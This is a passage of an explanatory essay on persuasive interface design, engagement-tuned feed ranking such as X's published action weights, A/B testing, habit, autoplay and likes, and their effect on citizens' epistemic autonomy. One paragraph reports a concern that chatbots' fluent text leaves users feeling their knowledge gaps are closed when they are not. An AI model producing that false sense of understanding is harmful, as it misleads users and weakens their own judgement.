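# Persuasive interface design, the attention economy and citizens' autonomous judgement

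## What the argument says and the ideas behind it

Persuasive interface design arranges screens, prompts and rewards to make people more likely to do or believe something. Companies have strong reasons to use it in the attention economy, a market in which services compete for people's time and attention and sell access to it, mostly to advertisers. Many psychologists, philosophers and policymakers argue that this harms democracy. They say digital services push people towards quick judgement instead of sustained thought, which weakens citizens' ability to form their own beliefs.

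An ordinary case illustrates their worry. A woman on a bus is scrolling through short videos. After a recipe, she sees a post claiming that the government plans to tax private pensions. Eleven thousand people have liked it, and her cousin has shared it. She shares it too within four seconds and moves on to a football clip.

Critics fit those four seconds into a chain of five claims:

1. Companies tune their services for engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent.
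2. That tuning selects certain interface features, such as the endless feed, the visible count of likes and the one-tap share button.
3. Those features favour heuristic processing, which is judging by simple cues, such as a source's familiarity or the number of likes, and not by the content of the arguments.
4. Repeated use reduces deliberation, outside the feed as well as in it.
5. The result undermines epistemic autonomy, a person's capacity to govern the forming of their own beliefs, including the decision whom to trust.

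Each claim can be true while the next is false. A company that optimizes for time spent might offer hour-long lectures if those hold its audience. An endless feed might lengthen the woman's evening without changing how she weighs a claim about pensions. She might judge by cues on the bus and still read two newspapers carefully before she votes. Or she might deliberate less than she did ten years ago, yet have chosen her sources so well that she remains in charge of her beliefs. Because the argument depends on all five claims, someone who gives each an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give the whole argument about a 33% chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

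The conclusion could also hold without the middle of the chain of reasoning. Even a reader who patiently weighs every argument on her screen depends on which arguments reach it, and a company could limit those without hurrying her.

### Attention, persuasion and choice

The oldest strand of the argument comes from Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reproduces parts of his 1971 essay on how organisations should handle information. Simon began with the example of his neighbours' rabbits. A world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce, because rabbits eat it. Information similarly consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Hapgood's *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (2018) identifies Simon's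 contribution as shifting the focus from the supply of information to the scarcity of attention.

Simon concluded that a new information system reduces the demands on people's attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out. By this design rule, a modern recommender system, which selects and orders what each user sees, does well because it reduces millions of posts to a few dozen. But Simon had in mind organisations that wanted to save their own members' attention, whereas a company that sells advertising has a reason to use up as much of its users' attention as it can.

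That commercial motive turns scarcity into an attention economy. *Fractured Reality* (Scharfbillig, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2026) defines the term as a system in which organisations and creators deliberately structure content to acquire, keep and monetise attention. The definition leaves out rest, reflection and walks in nature, which also take attention but which no third party is trying to sell. Simon's point about scarcity therefore does not establish that companies tune for engagement, since public libraries face the same scarcity and have no such incentive.

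B. J. Fogg, a psychologist at Stanford University, supplied the idea that software can persuade people. In *Persuasive Technology* (2003) he described interactive computer systems designed to change attitudes or behaviour, and he catalogued their techniques. "Reduction" cuts the number of steps between a person and an action, "tailoring" fits the message to the individual, "suggestion" means prompting people when a prompt will work best, and "conditioning" rewards the wanted behaviour. The woman's share button is a clear example of reduction. Fogg also listed advantages that software has over human persuaders: it can repeat a request indefinitely, draw on large stores of data and reach millions of people at once. Many of his examples were benign, such as programs that help people to exercise, and his definition ruled out coercion and deception. Dark patterns are interface designs that deceive,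 pressure or obstruct users into choices that serve the provider. They therefore fall outside his definition of persuasive technology, although critics often discuss the two together.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term "choice architecture" for the way options are arranged and presented, which affects what people choose. Their book *Nudge* (2008) opens with a school cafeteria, where the order of the dishes changes what children eat and someone has to choose an order. A nudge is a change in choice architecture that steers behaviour without forbidding options or greatly changing their cost. Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to leave people better off by their own standards, but the same methods also work for someone with other aims.

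*Technology and Democracy*, a report by the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (2020), gives the everyday example of people in a restaurant, who order a small, medium or large drink and never ask for 362 millilitres. It also explains why the idea matters more online. A city may need years to build bicycle lanes, while a company can change a default setting for all its users almost at once and at little cost. Since every screen has to be arranged somehow, a complaint against feeds must concern the direction of the steering, its concealment, or how hard people find it to resist, and not just the fact that feeds steer people.

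### Two ways of judging a message

To explain how a person on a bus weighs a claim about pensions, which the ideas above do not cover, critics use two models of persuasion that social psychologists developed mainly in the 1980s.

In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, "elaboration" means thinking about the arguments that bear on an issue, which people do to varying degrees along a continuum. Near the high end, called the central route, whether a message persuades depends on the quality of its arguments. Near the low end, called the peripheral route, cues such as an attractive or expert source have more influence. How much someone elaborates depends on motivation, for instance whether the issue affects them, and on ability, which includes time, knowledge and freedom from distraction.

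An experiment that Petty and Cacioppo published with Rachel Goldman in 1981 illustrates the model. Students heard a proposal that their university should introduce a compulsory final examination. Some believed it might start the following year, and others believed it was ten years away. The researchers also varied whether the arguments were strong or weak and whether the source was expert. The strength of the arguments most influenced students whom the examination might affect, while the expertise of the source most influenced the rest. The model also predicts that attitudes people reach by the central route last longer and better resist attack. If feeds do move people towards the peripheral route, they should therefore produce many opinions that are easy to change, which is a different danger from producing fixed false ones.

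Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes a similar distinction. In systematic processing, people carefully examine the arguments and evidence. In heuristic processing, they apply learned rules, such as "experts are usually right" or "if so many people agree, there is probably something in it". Chaiken and her collaborators added that people keep thinking, if they are able to, until they are as confident in a judgement as they want to be. People therefore put in more effort when higher stakes make them want more confidence, or when a doubt makes them less confident. The woman on the bus probably wanted very little confidence before sharing a post, and seeing her cousin's name gave her enough. The same cue would not have been enough if she had been about to move her own pension.

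Popular versions of the argument tend to leave out two further features of Chaiken's model. People can use both modes at once, so a trusted name can affect how someone reads an ambiguous argument. People also have motives other than accuracy, including the wish to defend a belief they value or to make a good impression. Someone may process the evidence systematically to protect a conclusion, and the effort then brings them no closer to the truth.

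In the terms of both models, a feed could reduce a person's ability by leaving little time for each item, lower their motivation by making each item seem trivial, and supply names and counts as cues. Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev (2021), in *Technology and democracy*, compare a feed with a newsstand, where buying a paper takes a single decision. A feed's reader makes a small decision about every post, and each one is another chance to trust a poor source. They add that these decisions can also make a person's news more varied.

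Many writers describe this using the terms "System 1" and "System 2", which Daniel Kahneman popularised in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). System 1 is fast, automatic and largely effortless thinking, and System 2 is slow thinking that demands effort. These terms only partly match those of the persuasion models. Kahneman's terms cover all kinds of judgement, from reading a facial expression to multiplying two numbers, while the persuasion models deal with how people respond to messages. A person can also apply a heuristic deliberately, as when a busy voter decides to follow the advice of a trusted organisation. Some psychologists doubt that thinking divides into two kinds.

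### Epistemic autonomy and why democracies need it

The working definition of epistemic autonomy includes deciding whom to trust. The busy voter shows why, since nobody can personally check both the safety of a vaccine and the state of the public finances. People who rely on others still govern their own beliefs as long as they have some say over which sources they use, can notice when those sources fail, and can change their minds for reasons they would accept on reflection. Philosophers disagree about what autonomy demands, but this definition is enough to state the argument.

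Autonomy in this sense is different from being right. If a hidden filter removed every falsehood from the woman's feed, her beliefs would be more accurate, but she would have no more control over them. She could also choose her sources with care and still be wrong about the pension tax. A test of truth discernment, which measures how much more often people believe or share true items than false ones, therefore gives only indirect evidence about epistemic autonomy.

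Democratic theorists care about autonomous judgement for two reasons. The first is the quality of collective decisions. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if each voter is more likely than not to be right on a question with one correct answer, and voters err independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the electorate grows. If 101 voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, but if they all copy one source that is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority does no better than the source. The Joint Research Centre describes an online version of this problem, in which several people share the same article, each adding a comment, and readers tend to count them as separate witnesses. Condorcet's result supports independent judgement, but it supports autonomy only in part, since people may freely choose the same source.

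The other reason is legitimacy. Jürgen Habermas and other deliberative theorists hold that laws get their authority from an open exchange of reasons among citizens. On that view, it matters how voters form their opinions. A vote gives a government less authority if someone obtained it by exploiting the voter's weaknesses, even if the voter happened to choose well.

### How the strands reached policy

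In its 2020 report the Joint Research Centre brought these ideas together for European lawmakers. Policymakers had concentrated on who was acting online and what content they spread. The authors, many of them behavioural scientists, proposed to start from behaviour, because human psychology stays fairly stable while technology changes, and rules that rest on it should age better. They identified four "pressure points" that arise when people meet an online environment with little public oversight:

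- the attention economy;
- choice architectures;
- algorithmic content curation, meaning the automated selection and ranking of what people see;
- misinformation and disinformation.

The first half of the five-claim chain is easy to find in that list, but the claim about heuristic processing has less support. According to the report, people can think analytically but do not always deliberate carefully, and when they do not, they respond to likes much as laboratory animals respond to rewards. This concerns what keeps people posting and leaves open how they judge a claim.

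Some of the report's most striking causal evidence concerns offline conduct. Researchers in Germany found more attacks on refugees in municipalities where more people used the Facebook page of the far-right party AfD. The link disappeared where and when technical faults cut off access. This is good evidence that social media can affect what people do offline, but it does not show that the attackers had stopped deliberating, or that an interface feature rather than the messages was responsible. Lewandowsky, a lead author of both Joint Research Centre reports, acknowledged with Pomerantsev that the wider evidence is mixed. Protest movements have relied on the same platforms, and a comparison of 157 countries linked internet access to lower official corruption.

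The second report, *Fractured Reality*, appeared in April 2026. Scharfbillig and colleagues kept all four pressure points but arranged the problem on three levels: technology acting on human cognition, the business models behind the technology, and the geopolitics of who controls it. They see the business model as the root of the problem and call blaming individuals for being misinformed a misdiagnosis. The harm they fear has also changed, from belief in particular falsehoods to the loss of any common ground on which citizens can disagree. They add two concepts that bear directly on epistemic autonomy. People with a "News Finds Me" perception feel that they need not look for news to be well informed. "Epistemia" is their name for what may follow when chatbots join social media, as fluent text makes users feel that a gap in their knowledge has closed when it has not.

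The standard of proof also changed. The 2020 paper describes itself as a synthesis of peer-reviewed literature. The later paper adopts "minimum viable evidence", under which tests of a remedy begin before researchers have firmly established the harm, and it accepts preprints from reputable teams. It argues that science moves slowly, that companies withhold data and that democracies may not have time to wait. This standard is reasonable for deciding when to start a trial, but weaker for deciding whether a step in the argument is true.

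Both reports discuss autonomy, but the 2026 report's remedy under "restoring user autonomy" is mainly a wider choice of recommender systems, which would let people replace a platform's ranking with one they prefer. This would give the woman on the bus control over her feed. She might use it to find better sources on pensions, or to avoid every claim she dislikes.

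## Why systems tuned for engagement favour automatic behaviour

Critics start their argument with the claim that companies tune their services for engagement. X (formerly Twitter) is the best place to check this claim because the company has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. In August 2026 it added the numbers that determine how much each kind of user behaviour counts.

### How software ranks a feed

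When someone opens such a feed, the recommender system first gathers candidate posts. X (2026) says in its notes on the code that these are recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts by strangers. To find the latter, the software represents the user's past engagement and every available post as lists of numbers, then picks the posts whose numbers best match hers. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen and anything from accounts she has blocked.

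A neural network then estimates how likely she is to take each of about fifteen actions on each remaining post. The actions include liking, replying, reposting, lingering, muting the author and reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results:

score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ × P(a | u, i)

Here P(a | u, i) is the estimated probability that user u will take action a on post i, wₐ is the weight the company gives that action, and Σₐ means "add up over all actions". The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed, after adjustments that stop one author from filling it. X says it has removed every hand-designed measure of relevance, so the estimates are based on what users did before.

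In *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, the Russian journalist Antipov (2026) lists the weights that X published on 13 August. The table applies four of them to two posts about pensions, using probabilities invented for illustration.

| Action | Weight | Probability for a calm explainer | Probability for an angry claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.002 | 0.03 |
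| Copy the link | 20 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| **Score** | | **0.037** | **0.124** |

The angry claim scores more than three times as high because the user is more likely to reply to it, even though she is less likely to like it and twice as likely to dismiss it.

In X's code, each weight multiplies the estimated probability of an action. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight, −234, to have any effect. Some readers of the code concluded from this weight that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a note the next day to correct them.

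These numbers change often. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports one reading of the code Twitter released in 2023, in which a reply counted as much as 27 retweets. By August 2026, a reply counted as much as five retweets. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who reads each release, found further changes in early December. X had also begun to label posts that fish for replies, and according to its notes, predicted replies to those posts count for nothing. Mick could not confirm that this rule was in use, because one switch is missing from the public code.

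X's formula supports the critics' first claim because it has no term for whether a post is true or whether the user would be glad to have read it. But the weights do not obviously favour automatic behaviour. Copying a link and writing a reply take more effort than liking a post, and the formula gives them more weight. Pressing "not interested" is a deliberate request. If tuning for engagement favours automatic behaviour, the reason must lie in how companies choose their designs and in what behaviour reveals about users.

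### A/B tests as a selection process

Companies choose weights and many other details with A/B tests. They show two randomly chosen groups of users different versions of the service and keep the version that does better on a target, such as time spent or the share of users who return. Because users are assigned at random, a difference between large groups is good evidence that the design caused it.

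Repeated many times, this process works like selective breeding. Each round keeps the variants that raise the target metric, and the next round starts from them. Nobody has to know why a variant won. An engineer may try a shorter delay before the next video simply because it is easy to test. If the shorter delay wins because viewers no longer have time to decide whether to stop, the test records only that they watched more.

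*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned X users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. It found that moving to the algorithmic feed increased engagement. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes another experiment on X, in which a browser extension removed hostile political posts from some users' feeds. Those users spent slightly less time on the site and gave fewer likes. A company that tests changes and keeps those that increase time on the site and likes would reject this filter, even if none of its staff wanted a more hostile feed.

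### Why a longer session may be a worse one

A/B testing for engagement would do no harm if people spent more time only on things they valued more. Economists call this assumption "revealed preference", meaning that people's choices show what they want. A "stated preference" is what people say they want when asked.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a bowl of potato chips at a party to show how the assumption fails. A guest empties the bowl, and the host has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away, and the host can't tell which from the empty bowl.

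In a simplified model, after each item in a feed the user continues automatically to the next with probability p, and each item takes her 1 unit of time. A session then averages 1/(1 − p) items.

- **Design A** shows items worth 2 units each, with p = 0.5. She sees 2 items on average, for a net value of 2 × (2 − 1) = +2.
- **Design B** shows items worth 0.5 units each, with p = 0.9. She sees 10 items on average, for a net value of 10 × (0.5 − 1) = −5.

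An A/B test that counts items viewed would pick Design B by five to one.

The illustration leaves out the user's own judgement about when to stop and whether to open the app at all. Kleinberg and colleagues include both. They treat the user as two decision-makers, an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", and they count the second one's preferences as the user's real ones. The labels are shorthand, and the model does not depend on the psychology that usually goes with them. It has four parameters:

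- p, or "moreishness", is the probability that an item draws the user automatically to the next one.
- q, or "span", is the probability after each item that her considered self still wants more.
- v̄ is the average value of an item to her considered self while that interest lasts.
- W is the value of what she would otherwise do with the time an item takes.

A session then has two phases. In the first she still wants to be there, and each item gives her v̄ − W on average. In the second she has had enough, but impulse carries her on, and each item costs her W. If S is her net benefit from a session and T is the number of items she views, their expected values are:

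E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the first expression is negative, her considered self foresees the loss and she never opens the app. The simplified illustration differs in that Design B attracts only a user who does not foresee the loss.

The main results follow from these two lines. Suppose content has v̄ = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and the company increases only its moreishness, p. At p = 0 the user views 5 items and gains 10 units. At p = 0.5 she views 6 and gains 9, and at p = 0.9 she views 14 and gains 1. When p reaches about 0.91 she views 15 items and gains nothing. Engagement climbs steadily up to that point, and just beyond it she quits "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the level of moreishness that maximises engagement in this case leaves the user with zero benefit.

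If more moreish content is also more valuable, engagement and benefit can rise together for a while before they diverge. The paper also proves that when the content that maximises engagement is worse for the user than the best available, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. A viewer of that series might be thinking carefully throughout, so a gap between engagement and benefit does not prove that people are acting on impulse. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, a company that maximises engagement does nearly as well for users as one that could measure their benefit directly.

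A company that watches only session lengths cannot tell which situation it is in. The formula for T is symmetric in p and q, so swapping their values leaves session lengths unchanged. With v̄ = 6, W = 1, q = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the user stays for 11 items on average and gains 49 units of benefit. If q and p are swapped, so that q = 0.5 and p = 0.9, she still stays for 11 items on average but gains only 1 unit. The distribution of session lengths is also the same in both cases, so collecting more sessions would not help the company tell them apart.

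The company in this model wants only to make its users happy, but it mistakenly infers their wishes from their behaviour. On this account, a public broadcaster or a subscription service that ranked by viewing time could make the same mistake, whereas the European Commission's 2026 report called the business model the root of the problem. Advertising gives a company a further reason not to correct the mistake.

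The model is theoretical, so it shows what could happen but does not measure the size of p on real services. It also does not cover how people form beliefs.

### What audits have found

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of whether engagement matches people's wishes. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers separately collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, and answered further questions if it was political.

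The researchers measured each difference in standard deviations, which show how much the tweets in the chronological feed varied. Tweets that the ranking selected expressed more anger than the chronological ones (0.47 standard deviations), more anxiety (0.23) and more sadness (0.22). If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. The ranked political tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side (0.24 each), and they made readers feel worse about their political opponents (−0.17). The pattern was similar when GPT-4 rated the tweets instead.

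As Milli and colleagues point out, a comparison with a chronological feed cannot settle whether people wanted what Twitter's ranking showed them. Someone might follow a mixture of accounts and prefer their angriest tweets, but have no way to ask for only those. Asking participants about each tweet addresses that possibility. They did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking had chosen for them, and this remains one of the central findings in the version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. For political content at least, the ranking followed people's behaviour more closely than their stated preferences.

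People may describe themselves to researchers as more high-minded than they are, in which case their clicks are a better guide to what they want. The study also did not measure how quickly or thoughtlessly people engaged, so although it found a gap between revealed and stated preferences, it did not show that automatic behaviour caused it.

More recent work on X suggests that arguments partly explain why the feed matches users' values poorly. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, link this mismatch to tensions within engagement itself. Stanford (2026), in its account of the study, explains that X treats engagement as a proxy for interest and gives replies especially heavy weight. A user who keeps rebutting posts she detests will therefore receive more of them. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait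 and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that self-described Democrats saw more of this material, for reasons that remain unclear.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), which used AI agents in place of human volunteers, found a similar imbalance. A For You feed amplified toxic content by 39% and polarising content by 32%. It amplified toxic content by 80% for left-leaning users, but there was no significant effect for right-leaning users. If hostile posts triggered the same reflex in everyone, a system trained on that reflex should have amplified them for both groups. The feed also amplified right-leaning posts for left-leaning users by 22%, which fits better with a system that shows people opponents to argue with. Writing a rebuttal can be impulsive, but it is much less automatic than absent-minded scrolling.

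*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) examines how automatic behaviour affects software trained on it. Psychologists have found more prejudice in snap decisions than in slow ones, so the paper reasons that software trained on snap decisions should absorb prejudice that users would not endorse on reflection, and that the error should grow as the behaviour becomes more automatic.

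Researchers compared two Facebook algorithms. News Feed learned from people's fairly automatic reactions to friends' posts, whereas People You May Know learned from their more careful decisions about whom to befriend. The audit found significant bias in News Feed against people outside the user's own group. It was less likely to show white users the posts of their Black friends, and less likely to show Muslim users the posts of their Hindu friends. The researchers detected no such bias in People You May Know.

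This is the closest evidence for the idea that engagement systems copy automatic behaviour in particular, but the comparison alone is only suggestive. The two tools differ in more than the speed of the choices behind them. One ranks posts and the other ranks people, and Facebook may have checked one of them for bias more thoroughly. Agan and her co-authors therefore also designed randomised online experiments around the same idea. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute explains that the researchers call slower decisions "preferences" as shorthand, and accept that nobody can know for certain what a person truly wants.

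### Surveys and long-term retention

Companies can reply that they already look beyond clicks. Many ask users how satisfied they are, and many judge a change by whether people are still using the service months later. If people return only to services they value, aiming for retention would serve their considered wishes.

Kleinberg and colleagues agree that surveys can help. A company could ask users how much they had wanted to view and compare the answer with how much they viewed. In the earlier example with p = 0.9, the user wanted 5 items but viewed 14, and the 9 extra items indicate how moreish the content is. A company could also check how satisfaction changes with session length. If it rises and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish, which would be a reason to help people stop.

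Surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than clicks, so a company cannot easily use them to rank every post for every user, but it can use them to learn when to distrust engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports on a workshop of 18 people with hands-on experience of ranking, drawn from seven major platforms, three universities and a research institute. The participants saw "much unrealized potential" in surveys and similar signals, but also serious technical barriers, including the amount and quality of the data.

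Buttons such as "not interested" are an easier way to ask people about their preferences. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed the high weight on negative feedback in the 2023 code because it lets people teach the system what they do not want, but favoured clearer controls. By Mick's count, X strengthened the negative weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in early December. But the weight on a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so a predicted "not interested" outweighed about 86 predicted likes in August and only about 79 in December.

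Retention takes account of the user's considered judgement, because that judgement decides whether she opens the app tomorrow. Measuring it would eventually reveal the problem with Design B in the simplified illustration, which might win a one-week test but lose a one-year test as people noticed that it left them worse off. But a system can meet a retention target while giving users much less than it could. The user who views 14 items and gains 1 unit keeps coming back, although less moreish content of the same quality would have given her 10. People also return because their friends or customers are there, whether or not they enjoy the visit.

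Because platforms test their rankings for user retention, Milli and colleagues predicted that Twitter's ranked feed would leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious than the chronological one. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. This prediction was the only one of the study's five main hypotheses that failed.

The researchers built a third feed for each participant from the tweets that person said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranked feed, but possibly more posts that agreed with what the person already believed.

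## How feeds, notifications and rewards keep people using a service

Companies run repeated A/B tests and keep the versions that make people stay longer or return sooner. Critics usually name the same features: autoplay, endless feeds, notifications, unpredictable rewards, streaks and likes. Researchers have tested some of these much more thoroughly than others. Most explanations of how these features work start with habit.

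### Habit, preference and addiction

Suppose the woman on the bus first opened her app because a friend had mentioned a recipe. Waiting at the stop was the cue, opening the app was the response, and finding something she enjoyed was the reward. After a few hundred repetitions, she opens the app at the stop without deciding to. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) describes a habit as an originally rewarded action that repetition has made automatic, so that it persists even when it conflicts with the person's goals.

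Suppose a woman opens a recipe app every day on the train to work. If she opened it only because she liked it, she would stop soon after the feed became dull, but a habit would keep her opening it for a while. Driving to work instead would remove the cue of the train ride and weaken the habit, even if she liked recipes as much as ever.

Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think* lists the typical symptoms of addiction as difficulty controlling use, cravings, withdrawal, and continued use despite harm or the risk of it. Someone can have a strong habit without any of these symptoms.

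Economists use "habit formation" more broadly, to mean that using something more now leads to using it more later, for whatever reason. For example, someone who practises the guitar may play more next year because she has become good at it.

### Autoplay and the endless feed

The end of a chapter and the closing credits of a film are what psychologists call "stopping cues", moments when people can decide whether to go on. Autoplay and infinite scroll remove them. On Netflix, the next episode starts after five seconds unless the viewer stops it. A user of an endless feed still has to swipe but never reaches the bottom.

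*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) recruited 76 regular Netflix users in the United States and randomly assigned half of them to disable autoplay for 10 to 17 days. The researchers then compared each group's viewing records with those from the previous six months. Relative to the control group, people without autoplay watched 21 fewer minutes a day, and their sessions were 17.6 minutes shorter. These differences are large, since participants had previously watched about 50 minutes a day in sessions of about 56 minutes. The average pause between episodes grew by 24 seconds.

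This is good evidence that autoplay lengthens viewing, although the size of the effect is uncertain with only 38 people in each group. Netflix's records also count video that plays after the viewer has left the room or fallen asleep. Several participants used Netflix to fall asleep, so some of the 21 minutes may have gone unwatched.

It is less clear whether the shorter sessions were better. Before the experiment, 95% of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix. Afterwards, about half of those who had switched autoplay off planned to turn it back on, often because they disliked reaching for the remote. About a third planned to leave it off. One of them had noticed that it was the third episode when reaching for the remote again.

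The evidence on infinite scroll is less direct. *Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024) cites earlier work that associates it with mindless scrolling, long sessions and regret, but this may be because people who are already bored or tired scroll more. *Can't Stop* (2026) tests ways to interrupt scrolling through short videos. After 15 minutes without a break, one version gradually covers the screen with up to 3,000 spots, while others also use vibration. Because the feed remains endless, the experiment can show whether an obstacle helps people stop, but not how much longer they scrolled because the feed had no end.

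Endless feeds may also affect how aware people are of what they are doing. Baughan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied this in *I Don't Even Remember What I Read*, using Chirp, an app they built for reading Twitter. Over four weeks, 43 people each used four versions of it. Some versions divided the feed into short lists and marked the point below which the user had already seen everything. Others showed usage statistics and asked every 20 minutes whether the user wanted to continue. The app occasionally asked people whether they were using it "without really paying attention".

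Eighteen of the 43 participants agreed at least once, 58 times in total. In interviews, one participant compared the experience to forgetting that you are driving and then snapping back, and others said they lost track of time. The researchers call this state "normative dissociation", an ordinary absorption in which people lose track of time and of themselves. It also happens with novels and daydreams, and some participants valued it as a rest.

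Reading from lists and reaching the "already seen" marker were both associated with less inattention. But the researchers averaged each person's answers by day, so they could not tell whether the marker came before or after the more attentive moments. They had also told participants that the study was about people's control over their use, and Facebook paid for part of the work. Chirp showed tweets in chronological order, which suggests that people can scroll absently even when no system ranks their feed for engagement.

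### Notifications, unpredictable rewards and streaks

Switching off autoplay shortened people's Netflix sessions but had no detectable effect on the time between them. Critics point to other features to explain why people come back.

A notification is a cue that the company can send at any time. One of Baughan's interviewees described how a notification led them to the home feed and then into scrolling. People also visit without any prompt. In a survey of American smartphone users by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, more than 70% said they often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up, so waking may be a sufficient cue for them. To measure what notifications add, an experiment would have to withhold them from some users at random and count all visits, including those that began without one.

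The argument that unpredictable rewards keep people using a service comes from experiments on laboratory animals. A rat that receives food after a varying number of lever presses will press steadily and keep pressing long after the food stops. Refreshing a feed seems similar, because it might bring a message from a friend or nothing of interest. Baughan and colleagues report that designers use such "variable rewards" to keep users hunting for new content. Turner and colleagues suggest that intermittent rewards and infinite scroll may make people rely more on habit, but they did not test this hypothesis. A direct test would give two groups the same number of rewards, one group on a regular schedule and the other on an irregular one.

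Streaks count the days in a row on which someone has used a service. On Snapchat, two friends keep a streak alive by sending each other pictures every day, and the count ends if either misses a day. Skipping a day therefore means losing the streak, which is a bigger loss when the streak is longer. Psychologists have found that people often dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, which makes it plausible that streaks bring people back. That finding does not show how many visits a streak adds or whether users regret them. Some users may welcome streaks, such as someone learning Italian who wants a reason to practise every day.

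*Addictive Design and Digital Platforms*, by Spain's data protection and competition authorities (AEPD and CNMC), lists push notifications, "periodic rewards", autoplay and endless scrolling among common examples of addictive design. The Netflix experiment measured an effect of autoplay, but the list gives no such measurement for the other three.

### Likes as rewards for posting

In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) asked whether people post for likes the way animals press levers for food. They analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 users of Instagram and three forums on men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening.

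In their theory, someone who posts often spends more effort, and someone who waits misses likes she could have had. A simple version of this trade-off uses τ for the time between posts, C for the effort of posting and R̄ for the average rate at which she earns likes:

cost(τ) = C/τ + R̄τ

The best waiting time before posting is τ = √(C/R̄), where R̄ is the rate at which a person earns likes, so people who earn likes faster should post sooner. Under this rule, a 1% rise in that rate shortens the wait by about 0.5%.

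In Lindström and colleagues' fuller model, users learn how often to post by trial and error. For about 70% of the Instagram users, it explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning. Users waited about 18% less time between posts, or roughly eight hours less, when their estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. Each 1% rise in that rate went with a 0.34% shorter wait, a smaller change than the simple rule predicts but in the same direction.

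Other things could produce the same pattern. A holiday, for instance, might give someone more and better photographs to post. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. Each post received between 0 and 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other, supposedly from other participants. The waits between posts differed by 10.9%, and people waited longer when they received fewer likes.

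The experiment shows that likes can speed up posting, at least over 25 minutes. It does not show that unpredictability matters, because the average number of likes changed between the two halves but the amount of variation did not. It also tested people who post, while the woman on the bus mostly reads. For her, a like count matters more as a cue for judging content, which is a separate effect. Lindström and colleagues say their data do not directly show whether heavy use is addictive.

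Turner and colleagues extended this work with 2,696 Twitter users. They compared seven models based on rewards, habit or both. The best models combined the two and fitted the data better than Lindström's model. People who posted more often relied somewhat more on habit. The study detected no link between habit and wellbeing.

In the model, habit is a tendency to repeat one's recent pace of posting regardless of likes. Someone who posts every morning for her job would also count as habitual, even if she thought carefully about each post.

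### How much use people would rather avoid

Habits can be welcome, so a measure of habit alone cannot show that people use a service more than they want to. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to separate habit from unwanted use. They estimated an economic model with a randomised experiment on about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. In *Digital addiction*, they later explained to policymakers how the estimate works (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026).

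The experiment had two treatments:

- **A bonus to measure habit formation.** For three weeks, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use. It fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, these people were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group.
- **Optional limits to measure self-control problems.** Other participants could set daily limits that would block an app from the next day. Nobody paid them to do so, but 89% set limits, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

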